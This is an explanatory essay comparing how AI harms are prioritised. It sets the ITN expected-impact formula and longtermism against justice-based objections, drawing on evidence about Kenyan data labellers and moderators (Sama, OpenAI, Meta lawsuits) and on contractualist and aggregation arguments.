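# Justice-based objections to ranking AI harms by total expected impact

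## How AI harms are ranked by scale, neglectedness and tractability

Artificial intelligence (AI) does harm in many ways, and the people who want to reduce that harm have limited money and time. A foundation with $1 million to give away, for example, could fund therapy for data workers, who are paid to label, write, rate or filter the material that companies use to train and run AI systems. Some of them filter violent and abusive content, which can traumatise them. The foundation could instead fund research on catastrophic risk from AI, which is the chance that advanced AI causes an event that kills a very large number of people or ends humanity.

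Production harms happen in the making of an AI system, and would happen even if the finished system never misled or injured anybody. Examples include trauma and underpayment among data workers. Behaviour harms come from what an AI system does once it exists. They include small, present harms, such as a chatbot giving a patient dangerous medical advice, as well as vast future ones, with catastrophe as the extreme case.

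Choosing between the two grants requires cause prioritization, which means comparing problems to decide which should get the next unit of money or effort. Anyone who wants to improve the world as much as possible has to choose among problems because resources are scarce, as the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, points out in its research agenda. The best-known method comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the ways of doing the most good. Its followers estimate how much good an extra dollar would do on each problem, weighting each possible result by its probability, and favour the problem with the highest figure. Catastrophic risk from AI tends to rank near the top. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice in this tradition, does not include harm to data workers by name on its current main list of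 pressing problems.

Arguments about that ranking often conflate scope with priority. Scope concerns which topics count as AI safety and so belong at a conference, in a laboratory's safety team or in a funder's programme. Priority concerns what gets the next dollar, and the formula that effective altruists use applies only to priority. A funder can consider trauma among data workers an AI safety problem and still give it nothing this year because another grant would do more good. Another funder can classify the same trauma as a labour rights issue outside AI safety and still think it the best use of the money. Widening the definition of AI safety therefore does not by itself redirect funding, and a low rank is not evidence that a problem lies outside the field.

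### The formula

The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry in the movement's online reference work, traces the method to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the grant-making project that became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. The letters stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, gave it a mathematical form in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted his version, with "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability:

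good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Scale is how much good it does to solve one per cent of the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a one per cent increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources, so it is high where little money has been spent. Multiplying the three terms cancels the percentages and leaves good done per dollar. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Effective altruism as mining for gold*, called this step mathematically trivial. It is useful in practice because the three terms are easier to estimate than their product.

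The formula also has a loose derivation in Cotton-Barratt's December 2014 essay *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, which models research problems that might turn out easy or very hard. He assumed that one more dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where z is all the money spent so far and k is a constant. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the dollar is worth kB/z. Here B corresponds to scale, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three factors and took the match as some evidence that they are robust. The evidence is modest because the form k/z already assumes that each dollar achieves less as spending grows.

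The case for neglectedness depends largely on diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so a crowded problem has fewer good ones left. This reasoning fails where returns stay constant or rise with spending. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder later proposed a variant for such cases that replaces neglectedness with a more general term, "leverage". The forum writer Arepo complained in *Against neglectedness* (2017) that effective altruists prize neglectedness with very little justification.

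*Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* acknowledges that few people put exact numbers into the equation in practice, though effective altruists still treat doing good as a mathematical problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* simplifies the calculation by scoring each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times more, and adding the scores instead of multiplying the factors. Comparing different kinds of problems also requires exchange rates. The guide treats a 1% cut in the risk of extinction as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year, but warns that such conversions are extremely uncertain and depend heavily on the user's values.

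Scores can differ enormously between problems. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that in 2016 the scores put risks from AI more than a thousand times above health in developing countries. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, still multiplies the three factors but makes a more restrained claim, that work on AI risks is "plausibly" another 100 times more impactful than work on the best global health programmes. It ranks loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics as the top three problems, nearly tied. The framework page advises against taking the largest ratios literally, because a very high score may just be the result of a mistake.

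All of these figures apply only to the next dollar spent. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this limit with two gold deposits, one small and easy to dig, the other large and harder. It can make sense to send the first miner to the small deposit and the next ten to the large one, so there is no single answer to which deposit has priority. Similarly, a funder can rank treatment for data workers below catastrophic risk at the margin and still think society as a whole, or the AI industry, should spend far more on treatment.

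### Two invented grants

A worked example shows how the three factors combine. Its figures are invented because nobody has measured how many healthy years data workers lose in total, or what fraction of catastrophic risk a million dollars removes.

Grant A gives $1 million to help data workers. Suppose AI work has harmed 100,000 of them and each stands to lose five years of healthy life. Funders now spend $10 million on the problem, and each 1% increase in spending solves 0.01% of the problem. Grant B gives $1 million to research on catastrophic AI risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which 8 billion people each lose 40 years. Funders now spend $1 billion on preventing it, and each 1% increase solves 0.001% of the problem.

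| | Grant A: data workers | Grant B: catastrophic risk | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem, in expected healthy years lost | 500,000 | 32 billion | |
| Scale: years gained per 1% solved | 5,000 | 320 million | B, by 64,000 times |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more resources | 0.01 | 0.001 | A, by 10 times |
| Neglectedness: % more resources from $1 million | 10 | 0.1 | A, by 100 times |
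| Healthy years gained by the grant | 500 | 32,000 | B, by 64 times |

The bottom row is the product of the three factors, and readers can check it against what each grant would do. Grant A treats 200 workers at $5,000 each and raises each worker's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. That makes 100 expected recoveries at five years each, or 500 years. Grant B lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in ten million. Multiplied by 8 billion people, that is the equivalent of 800 lives, or 32,000 years at 40 years each.

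Grant A's problem is 100 times more neglected and 10 times more tractable, a combined advantage of 1,000. Grant B still scores 64 times higher overall because the problem it addresses is 64,000 times larger. Advocates of work on AI risk often stress how neglected it is, which is true compared with global health or climate change. But AI risk is less neglected than a problem that receives only $10 million, so Grant B ranks higher here only because of scale.

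On 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale, a ratio of 64 is a gap of about 3.6 points. The organisation considers a gap of three points or fewer close, and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is four or more. Grant B's lead falls between these thresholds, so by that standard it is only suggestive.

With the invented figures, Grant A would draw level only if the chance of catastrophe were about 0.16% instead of 10%, assuming Grant B still removed the same fraction of the risk. Many specialists report a much higher chance than 0.16%. In a survey of AI researchers that the 2026 guide cites, the median estimate of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction was over 5%, and at exactly 5% Grant B still comes out ahead by 32 to 1. But the estimates are contested. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading arguments for expecting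 AI agents to seek power on a catastrophic scale fail to show that they will, and notes that the relative priority of immediate and distant AI harms is among the things at stake.

Grant A would also match Grant B if Grant B's tractability were 64 times lower. Effective altruists argue that errors this large are unusual. Cotton-Barratt's model uses the logarithm of the work still needed to solve a problem, so a bad guess about that amount will seldom change the answer by more than a factor of about ten. Thomas Kwa, in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), similarly argues that one cause can easily be 300 times larger than another, whereas a hundredfold difference in tractability is a strong claim that needs special reasons. If this is right, scale will decide most comparisons between a huge problem and a small one.

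But the argument holds only if present work might plausibly solve the problem. In Cotton-Barratt's own formula, tractability can fall towards zero when success is impossible or far out of reach. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay on quick calculations of this kind, warns against combining the full size of a problem with a standard assumption about tractability when today's work can reach only a small part of it. Grant B's figure of 0.001% is open to this criticism. A clinic can count recoveries, so a funder of Grant A could learn within a few years that the 50-point gain was really 20, but no comparable measurement would reveal a change of one in ten million in the probability of catastrophe.

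### What future people add

Everything so far counts only people alive today. This matters for the debate over justice because critics often attribute the ranking to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter most in a wide range of decisions.

Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019) rests on two assumptions. The first is that the expected number of future people is vast. If there is even a 1% chance that civilisation lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years, with 10 billion people living in each century, that number is a quadrillion (10¹⁵), or 100,000 for every person alive today. The second is that consequences matter equally whenever they happen. Discounting wellbeing by even 1% a year would defeat the argument, because everything after the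 next hundred years would then count for less than those hundred years.

The two philosophers then split the difference in expected value between two actions into a near part and a far part:

t × ΔS + (T − t) × ΔL

Here t is the length of the near future, say 100 years, T is the total length of time considered, and ΔS and ΔL are the average differences that the choice makes per unit of time in the near and the far future. Because T − t is so much larger than t, a very small ΔL can outweigh a large ΔS. On their figures, the best long-term action needs to achieve only about 1/100,000 as much per unit of time as the best short-term action. They accept that this makes strong longtermism plausible but doesn't prove it, because they still have to show that anyone can influence the far future. Preventing extinction is one of their main candidates for doing so, because its effects would last.

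In the invented example, cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten million saves 100 million expected future lives as well as the 800 present ones. If each future life also counts for 40 years, Grant B's expected benefit rises from 64 times Grant A's to about 8 million times. The two grants would be equal only if the chance of catastrophe fell to roughly one in 80 million. Counting future people therefore means that ordinary doubts about the size of the risk almost never change the ranking.

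Rejecting longtermism does not reverse this ranking, however. The 2026 career guide notes that a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of an event that would kill everyone is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives, not counting future generations. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks that AI risks would plausibly stay among the top issues for someone who cared only about people alive now, if they expected transformative AI as soon as 2030. Global health might come first for someone who did not expect this and did not share 80,000 Hours' other unusual commitments, such as concern for animals.

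### What the formula leaves out

Grant A's score depends on the number of healthy years lost, the money already spent and how much difference more money would make. It would be the same if the 100,000 workers had fallen ill after a flood instead of through their jobs. The formula has no separate term for who suffers the harm, how badly off they already were, who caused it or who profits from it. A healthy year for a labeller in poverty counts the same as one for a well-paid engineer at the company that uses the labels. The score also doesn't depend on how the years are spread across people. The 500 years could be 100 recoveries from trauma or one extra day of health for each of 182,500 people.

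The company's conduct can affect the ranking, but only through its effect on funding. If the company refuses to pay for treatment, less money goes to the problem, so the problem is more neglected and a donor's dollar scores higher. If the company would pay under pressure, the donor's dollar may be better spent elsewhere. In either case, the ranking doesn't account for what the company owes the workers.

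Critics who object to the ranking in the name of justice press four complaints:

- The method adds up gains and losses to different people as if one person lived them all, and so violates what philosophers call the separateness of persons.
- It gives no special standing to identifiable people who are suffering now over an expected number of unknown people who may suffer later.
- It treats harm to workers as one more misfortune to relieve, when others profit from that harm and may owe the workers a remedy.
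- It presents a contestable moral and political outlook as if it were neutral arithmetic.

Defenders' first answer to all four is that the formula leaves "good" undefined. 80,000 Hours measures scale mainly by wellbeing and takes a longtermist view, but tells readers with different values to use a different definition of scale. In Cotton-Barratt's talk, gold stands for whatever the audience values. Someone who thinks losing health to exploitation is worse than losing it to bad luck can give extra weight to the years of healthy life lost to exploitation and run the same calculation.

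This is correct as a point about the algebra, and it refutes the claim that the formula's form excludes justice. But in the invented example, each year that Grant A restores would have to count 64 times as much as a year that Grant B protects for the two grants to tie, and about 8 million times as much once future people are included. A critic might accept a weight of two or five for exploitation and still find the workers outranked. The weight might not favour Grant A alone, either, since a catastrophe that a few AI companies risked for profit would also wrong the people it killed. And any weight treats an injustice as a quantity that enough healthy years elsewhere could outweigh, which critics who appeal to the separateness of persons deny.

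## Who bears the costs of producing AI

Grant A's 100,000 workers are fictional, but the justice objections need evidence that making AI systems harms real, identifiable people while others profit from their work. Most of the public evidence comes from Kenya, and much of it concerns Sama, a San Francisco-based firm that hired people in Nairobi and Uganda to label data for technology companies.

### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

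In late 2021 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, needed to keep violent and sexual text out of its systems. Language models learn from huge quantities of internet text, some of which describes child abuse, murder and torture in detail. OpenAI built a second AI system to detect such passages, as Facebook had already done. The detector had to learn from examples that people had read and labelled, and OpenAI paid a company called Sama to do the labelling.

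OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, according to MobileSyrup's summary of a TIME magazine investigation. The contracts required OpenAI to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) reports that the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* cites TIME's calculation that the contract rate was six to nine times the labellers' take-home pay.

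At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work, for which the labellers would have taken home between $21,000 and $32,000 in total. Sama had to pay for supervisors, offices and taxes out of the difference, so not all of it was profit.

The work began in November 2021. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 450*, Sama told workers in February 2022 that the project was over and delivered the last labelled data in March, eight months ahead of schedule. Sama had started a separate pilot for OpenAI that involved sexual and violent images, some of them illegal in the United States, and it says it withdrew because of that content. Employees said managers had instead told them the reason was bad publicity from an earlier TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook.

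One labeller told TIME that he had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of sexual abuse, and described the work as torture. Sama says it provided counselling, but the workers TIME interviewed said their productivity targets made it hard to attend, and two said managers had refused them individual sessions and offered only group ones. OpenAI confirmed the labelling had contributed to its detection tool and defended the work as necessary for reducing violent and sexual content in training data.

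TIME's evidence on pay is strong because its reporter saw payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents. Its evidence on trauma is weaker because it rests on interviews with four employees who spoke anonymously. The interviews can show that the work hurt some people, but not how many of the three dozen or so labellers on the project.

Sama also defended the pay, saying in a statement quoted by BigDATAwire that it paid between $210 and $323 a month, more than double Kenya's minimum wage and well above a living wage. Over about 160 hours a month, that is $1.31 to $2.02 an hour, almost exactly TIME's range. Sama and its critics therefore roughly agree on the amount but compare it with different things. Kenya's minimum wage varies by occupation and place, and the labellers' pay was close to the minimum for some service jobs in Nairobi. Windows Central likened their pay to that of a Kenyan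 secretary or schoolteacher but gave no figures.

Losing the contract was itself a harm to at least some of the labellers. Most moved to lower-paid work without the $70 monthly bonus for explicit content, which was large compared with Sama's pay figures, and others lost their jobs. One employee said of the OpenAI project that "it was a way to provide for our families".

### Pay and job security since 2022

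Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford that scores employers on working conditions, has assessed Sama twice. In the first assessment, which Sama invited in 2023, the company initially scored zero out of ten, then five after promising 24 changes. In the second, which ended in October 2025, it scored three. The score fell partly because Fairwork had stopped giving credit for promises alone and could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 changes.

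Sama had left content moderation by then, so the second assessment is mainly evidence about data labelling. Fairwork found that Sama paid reliably and above the legal minimum. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest Kenyan salary to 30,805 shillings, or about $238, a month. Sama said it based its pay on a recognised method for calculating a living wage, but it left out the cost of feeding dependants, and the result was below independent estimates that include them. Workers described living "hand to mouth" and borrowing to get by.

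Sama's workers also had little job security. The company offered no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for several years. Between contracts it "benched" workers, leaving them without wages or benefits while they waited to learn whether it would rehire them. Those it didn't rehire got no severance pay. Some workers told Fairwork that fear of being benched made them work longer hours and kept them from complaining. Sama did provide paid leave and private health insurance to workers on fixed-term contracts, but not to casual workers.

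These findings are based on 32 interviews that Fairwork did not intend as a representative sample. It found the workers through unions, worker organisations, academic contacts and a call on social media, channels that probably attract people with grievances. A company-wide survey would have been the obvious way to correct for this, but Sama had turned one down and refused access to its sites. A low score also does not necessarily mean that a company falls below the standard, since Fairwork withholds a point whenever it lacks proof that the company meets it.

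Workers outside Africa also report low pay. Outlier is an online platform that pays people by the task to write and check material for AI systems. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a language worker in Portugal estimates earning about $4 an hour when unpaid training and meetings are included, and an American estimates less than $5. Both estimates are the workers' own and depend heavily on how much unpaid time each person counts.

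In April 2026 Meta ended a large contract with Sama. Sama then gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. That was about a third of the Kenyan workforce Fairwork had counted. Sama said its teams received living wages, full benefits and on-site counselling, according to a statement in Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*. Fairwork's findings contradict the claim about living wages.

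Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported in November that Sama had told creditors it was winding down and selling its assets because of lawsuits. A failing company's explanation to its creditors is not neutral evidence, and losing the Meta contract seven months earlier must also have hurt Sama. Former workers with claims against the company now have more reason to ask whether its clients are also liable.

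### The lawsuits over Facebook moderation

The best-known cases against Sama come from people who moderated Facebook, not from people who trained AI. Tech-ish, a technology site, reports that Sama's Nairobi office was Meta's moderation hub for Africa from 2019 to 2023. The cases are relevant to AI labour because moderators see the same kinds of material as the people who labelled text for OpenAI. But a social network would need moderators even if chatbots didn't exist, so harm to them doesn't automatically count as harm from producing AI.

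Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, brought the first case in 2022, alleging human trafficking and poor mental health support. He said he had earned about $2.20 an hour reviewing posts that included beheadings and child abuse, and that the job adverts had not mentioned such content. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Former employee sues Meta & its contractor Sama for alleged human trafficking*. Meta declined to comment directly on the case but has said it takes its responsibility to content reviewers seriously.

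A second, larger case followed in March 2023. Meta was moving its moderation work from Sama to another contractor, Majorel, and about 260 moderators in Nairobi faced redundancy. Some 185 people sued, calling the redundancies a sham. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they also accused Meta of telling Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. Meta replied that it had never employed the plaintiffs and that a Kenyan labour court had no power over a foreign company.

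The moderators won the first important rulings. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya found that Facebook was their "true employer", according to Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023). Foxglove, which supports the moderators, expected the ruling to have consequences around the world. *Trauma Experienced by Staff at Nairobi Facebook Hub recognised in Legal Ruling* reports that the judge also restored the moderators' jobs and ordered Meta to provide proper medical and psychiatric care. These were interim orders, which hold until a court decides the full case.

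The moderators asked the court to punish Meta for failing to pay them, but in December 2023 another judge found that Meta was not in contempt, according to JURIST's *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta* (2023). In September 2024 Meta lost its appeal on jurisdiction. The moderators are seeking $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, but that amount is a poor guide to what a court would award.

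The court was due to rule on both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed its decision (allAfrica, *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners*, 2026). On 27 April it ruled in favour of 187 former moderators. Ground News' brief account, *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (2026), mentions no damages and does not specify which allegations the judge accepted, so the ruling cannot be treated as proof of trafficking. Seven months later the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation for affected workers (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026).

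Another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million. One of them accuses the companies of abuse, of intimidation and of dismissing people who did not conform, as Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices.

### Teleperformance and the workers' organisations

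The dispute has since reached Europe. allAfrica's *Une multinationale française mise en accusation par plusieurs associations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the French trade union CGT and two Kenyan organisations sent a formal notice to Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company that bought Majorel in 2023. They accuse its Kenyan subsidiary of violating the basic rights of moderators and AI workers. Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer who heads the Oversight Lab, says the subsidiary recruits foreigners for their languages, tells immigration officials they are coming for training, and often leaves them without legal status and afraid to complain. Other allegations include intense surveillance, action against unions and a lack of psychological support.

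No court has ruled on any of this, and Teleperformance did not respond to journalists' requests for comment. The notice gave the company three months, until mid-December 2026, to enter mediation, after which the organisations can sue in France.

Kenyan workers have also organised. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who worked on Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI projects founded what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes as Africa's first union of content moderators. Two months later, former labellers on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament for stronger protections. The Data Labelers Association, which focuses on AI training, campaigns for better pay, benefits and mental health care, and for an end to strict non-disclosure agreements.

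Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company and then worked a second job impersonating sex chatbots. He told Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and that the work damaged his marriage. Asia has also written about the work for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which data workers investigate and describe their own workplaces. Such accounts reveal effects that an outside auditor might never think to ask about, such as damage to a marriage. However, the workers who write them have chosen to speak out and may not be typical.

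### How common trauma is

The best-known medical figures come from the second Facebook case. In a report filed with the Nairobi court in December 2024, Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed PTSD in 144 of the 185 moderators who were suing. A clinician's diagnosis is better evidence than a questionnaire, but all 144 had volunteered for assessment and were seeking damages from the companies they blamed for their condition. There was also no comparison group of people in other jobs to show how much of the illness came from the work.

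Selection can't explain the whole result, though. If the diagnoses are right and all 144 came from the group of about 260 moderators who faced redundancy in 2023, then at least 55% of that group had PTSD, which would be a very high rate for any workplace.

It would still be a rate for one team of Facebook moderators. Much of Sama's labelling was for clients in fields such as self-driving cars, retail and farming, where the images are rarely disturbing. The workers in Fairwork's second assessment complained mostly about targets, surveillance and exhaustion. One image annotator said that after a shift "you feel like your brain has been locked in a tiny container". That suffering is real but different from PTSD, and applying the moderators' rate to all data workers would greatly overstate the harm. For people who label violent or sexual material to train AI, the evidence is mainly testimony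 like Asia's and that of the workers TIME interviewed, which makes serious harm credible but doesn't show how common it is.

### How many people are affected

Nobody knows how many data workers there are. Fairwork counted more than 3,000 people at Sama in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. Coda Story cites an estimate of 100,000 people worldwide who moderate content for contractors, but most data workers do other tasks. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people do online gig work. That range is far too high for data workers because it includes designers, translators and programmers, though it also leaves out people who label data as employees in offices like Sama's.

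Secrecy makes data workers harder to count. OpenAI does not disclose which outsourcing firms it uses, and non-disclosure agreements discourage workers from naming their clients. Counting is also complicated because many people label data part-time or for several platforms at once. This uncertainty matters greatly for estimating the total harm, but much less for judging a grant like Grant A, which would treat the same 200 people however many others there were.

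AI also depends on mining, because chips, servers and batteries contain metals such as copper, tantalum and cobalt. The Democratic Republic of the Congo produces most of the world's cobalt. In 2016 Amnesty International cited a UNICEF estimate that about 40,000 children were working in mines in the south of the country, many of them mining cobalt. AI accounts for little of this harm, since cars and phones use far more cobalt than data centres do and the abuses began long before the AI boom. Critics who count mining among AI's harms need to estimate AI's share of demand, which is harder than tracing a data-labelling contract to an AI company.

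### Who owns, uses and profits from the systems

When TIME published its investigation in January 2023, OpenAI was reportedly negotiating with investors at a valuation of $29 billion. The contracts with Sama were worth about 1/145,000 of that, which suggests that OpenAI could have afforded to pay more. An extra $5 an hour for all 16,000 hours would have cost $80,000. The ratio does not measure what the labellers contributed, because ChatGPT also needed engineers, computing power and a lot of other data.

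The rise in OpenAI's value went to its owners. After a restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation and Microsoft each held roughly a quarter of the company, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI was still losing money, so the owners gained through the value of their shares rather than through distributed profits. The labellers had received wages and bonuses. The benefits of using ChatGPT are spread much more widely, and everyone who uses it without encountering descriptions of abuse, including users in Kenya, gains something from the filter.

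Kenya hopes to gain from the jobs as well. Fairwork cites a World Bank estimate that youth unemployment there is about 12%, and the president, William Ruto, has promised a million jobs in services that depend on information technology. Sama claimed to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty and to have raised its workers' incomes fourfold after four years. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, questions whether the fourfold rise happened. Even if it did, a before-and-after comparison can't separate Sama's effect from the raises people would have got elsewhere as they grew older and more experienced. Wages above the local alternatives still benefit the people who earn them, whether or not the arrangement is exploitative.

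Workers also bore much of the cost when clients left, because people in Nairobi lost jobs or income each time. The OpenAI project ended in 2022, Sama's moderation work in 2023 and its Meta labelling contract in 2026. Each ended after damaging publicity, which in 2026 included reports that Sama's reviewers had seen intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. The timing does not prove that publicity caused the clients or Sama to withdraw, but a campaign that drives clients away without securing pay or treatment for the workers could leave them worse off.

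## Why harms to different people may not add up

In the invented example, Grant B's total was 32,000 healthy years and Grant A's was 500. Both figures are sums across many people, and each worker whom Grant A cured would gain five years. Critics who appeal to the separateness of persons doubt that a total no one experiences can justify leaving a particular person in serious trouble.

### One person's choice and a whole society's

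The modern form of the objection comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls observed that a person can sensibly accept a loss now for a greater gain later, because the same person bears the loss and enjoys the gain. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, extends this reasoning to a whole society. It treats everyone's gains and losses as a single spectator would if he felt all their desires as his own. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons.

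Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People often accept a sacrifice for their own greater good, as when they go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later. But when some people sacrifice so that others may gain, no social entity enjoys the total, because there are only different individuals, some of whom have lost. Rawls and Nozick drew very different conclusions. Rawls wanted institutions that work to the advantage of the worst off, while Nozick thought it wrong to tax some people to help others. Since the point is compatible with both views, it can't settle by itself how a foundation should spend $1 million.

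It also covers two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a gain to one person doesn't compensate another person for a loss, however large the gain is. A labeller who can't sleep after reading descriptions of abuse is no better off because millions of people get a safer chatbot. Utilitarians can agree with this and still defend the labeller's loss by arguing that the others gain more.

A much stronger objection rules out adding harms to different people at all. As Curran (2025) explains the view in *Longtermism and aggregation*, nobody experiences the sum of many small harms, so it makes no sense to treat them as the basis of one large complaint. Taurek (1977) wrote in *Should the numbers count?* that "Suffering is not additive in this way", noting that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine.

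The compensation claim can't support this ban by itself, because it is true of every choice in which somebody loses. If a rescuer can save either five strangers or a sixth, whoever is left to die gets nothing from the survival of the others, so the lack of compensation can't rule out either option. Defending the ban also requires a premise about what would count as a justification to the person who loses.

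### The Transmitter Room

Contractualism offers such a premise. It holds that an act is wrong if it can't be justified to every person it affects. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) sets out the best-known version, in which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it.

In Scanlon's most famous example, equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if the rescuer waits. Most philosophers who discuss the case think the rescuer should act at once, though Bertram (2006) joked in a blog post, *Philosophers and the World Cup*, that it fails as an appeal to common moral convictions.

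Adding up the losses gives the opposite answer if the audience is large enough. Suppose an hour of shocks is a million times as bad as missing fifteen minutes of football. With a billion viewers, the audience's total loss is a thousand times Jones's.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, works through the contractualist answer. The rescuer first lists the principles that might apply, such as doing whatever makes things go best, or preventing serious harm to a few people even if this slightly inconveniences many. The rescuer then asks what each person could object to in each principle. Jones can object to any principle that would leave him in agony, and a viewer can object to any that would require interrupting the match. When the rescuer compares these objections one at a time, Jones's is far stronger than any single viewer's. Jones can therefore reasonably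 reject every principle that allows the rescuer to wait, while no viewer can reasonably reject the principle that requires the rescue.

The size of the audience doesn't matter because an objection to a principle counts only if it is a personal reason, meaning one based on how the principle would affect the objector's own life. A viewer can object that she missed a goal, but not that a billion strangers missed it too, and the viewers can't combine their complaints into a larger one.

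The rescuer in this case takes something away from the viewers, while a funder choosing between two grants only decides whom to help. Rethink Priorities argues that this difference makes the funder's case for helping the person with the most at stake stronger, if anything, because causing small harms is usually harder to justify than failing to prevent them.

### Three rules for competing claims

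A claim is a person's reason to be helped, and its strength depends on what that person stands to gain or lose. *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (Heikkinen, 2022) divides views about how to weigh claims into three groups, based on whether enough people with a smaller harm could ever outweigh one person with a greater harm.

- Full aggregation: always yes. Add up all the claims on each side and satisfy the larger total.
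- Non-aggregation: always no. Satisfy the strongest individual claim, however many weaker ones compete with it.
- Limited aggregation: only if the harms are close enough in seriousness. Many cases of paralysis can outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can.

Many people find the mixed answer natural. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% gave the mixed answer, that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a young adult's death but no number of mild headaches could. Another 31% thought neither could, and 4% thought both could. Voorhoeve acknowledges that the sample is a poor guide to public opinion, and it probably over-represents people interested in the question.

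The most precise version of limited aggregation is a rule that Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, named Aggregate Relevant Claims. As a procedure it has four steps:

1. Give a claim to everyone whose wellbeing is at stake.
2. Rate each claim. It is stronger the more the person would gain from help and the worse off the person would be without it.
3. Drop every claim that is too weak beside the strongest claim competing with it.
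4. Add up the claims that remain, weighted by strength, and choose the option with the largest total.

The third step is crucial, and Voorhoeve has a test for it. The test is whether the person with the weaker claim, caring about herself as much as morality allows, could put her own claim ahead of a stranger's. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend her own money on preventing it, even if the same money would cure a stranger's fatal illness. Giving the money away would be admirable but not required, so her claim counts. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so a claim to avoid a headache doesn't count when a life is at stake.

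John Halstead has objected that such a rule is designed to produce the verdicts its supporters already hold. Voorhoeve replies that judgements about cases and general principles can legitimately support each other, and that the test identifies a real difference, because even from the headache sufferer's own point of view, the dying person should come first. But the test depends on a prior judgement about how selfish a person is allowed to be, so people who disagree about that will draw the line in different places.

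A small example with invented figures shows how the three rules differ. A fund can take only one of three actions, each of which is certain to work. The strength ratings already account for how badly off each person would be without help.

| Option | Strength of each claim | Number of people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure a moderator of lifelong trauma | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Spare labellers two years of depression | 20 | 15 | 300 |
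| Spare chatbot users a minute's irritation | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

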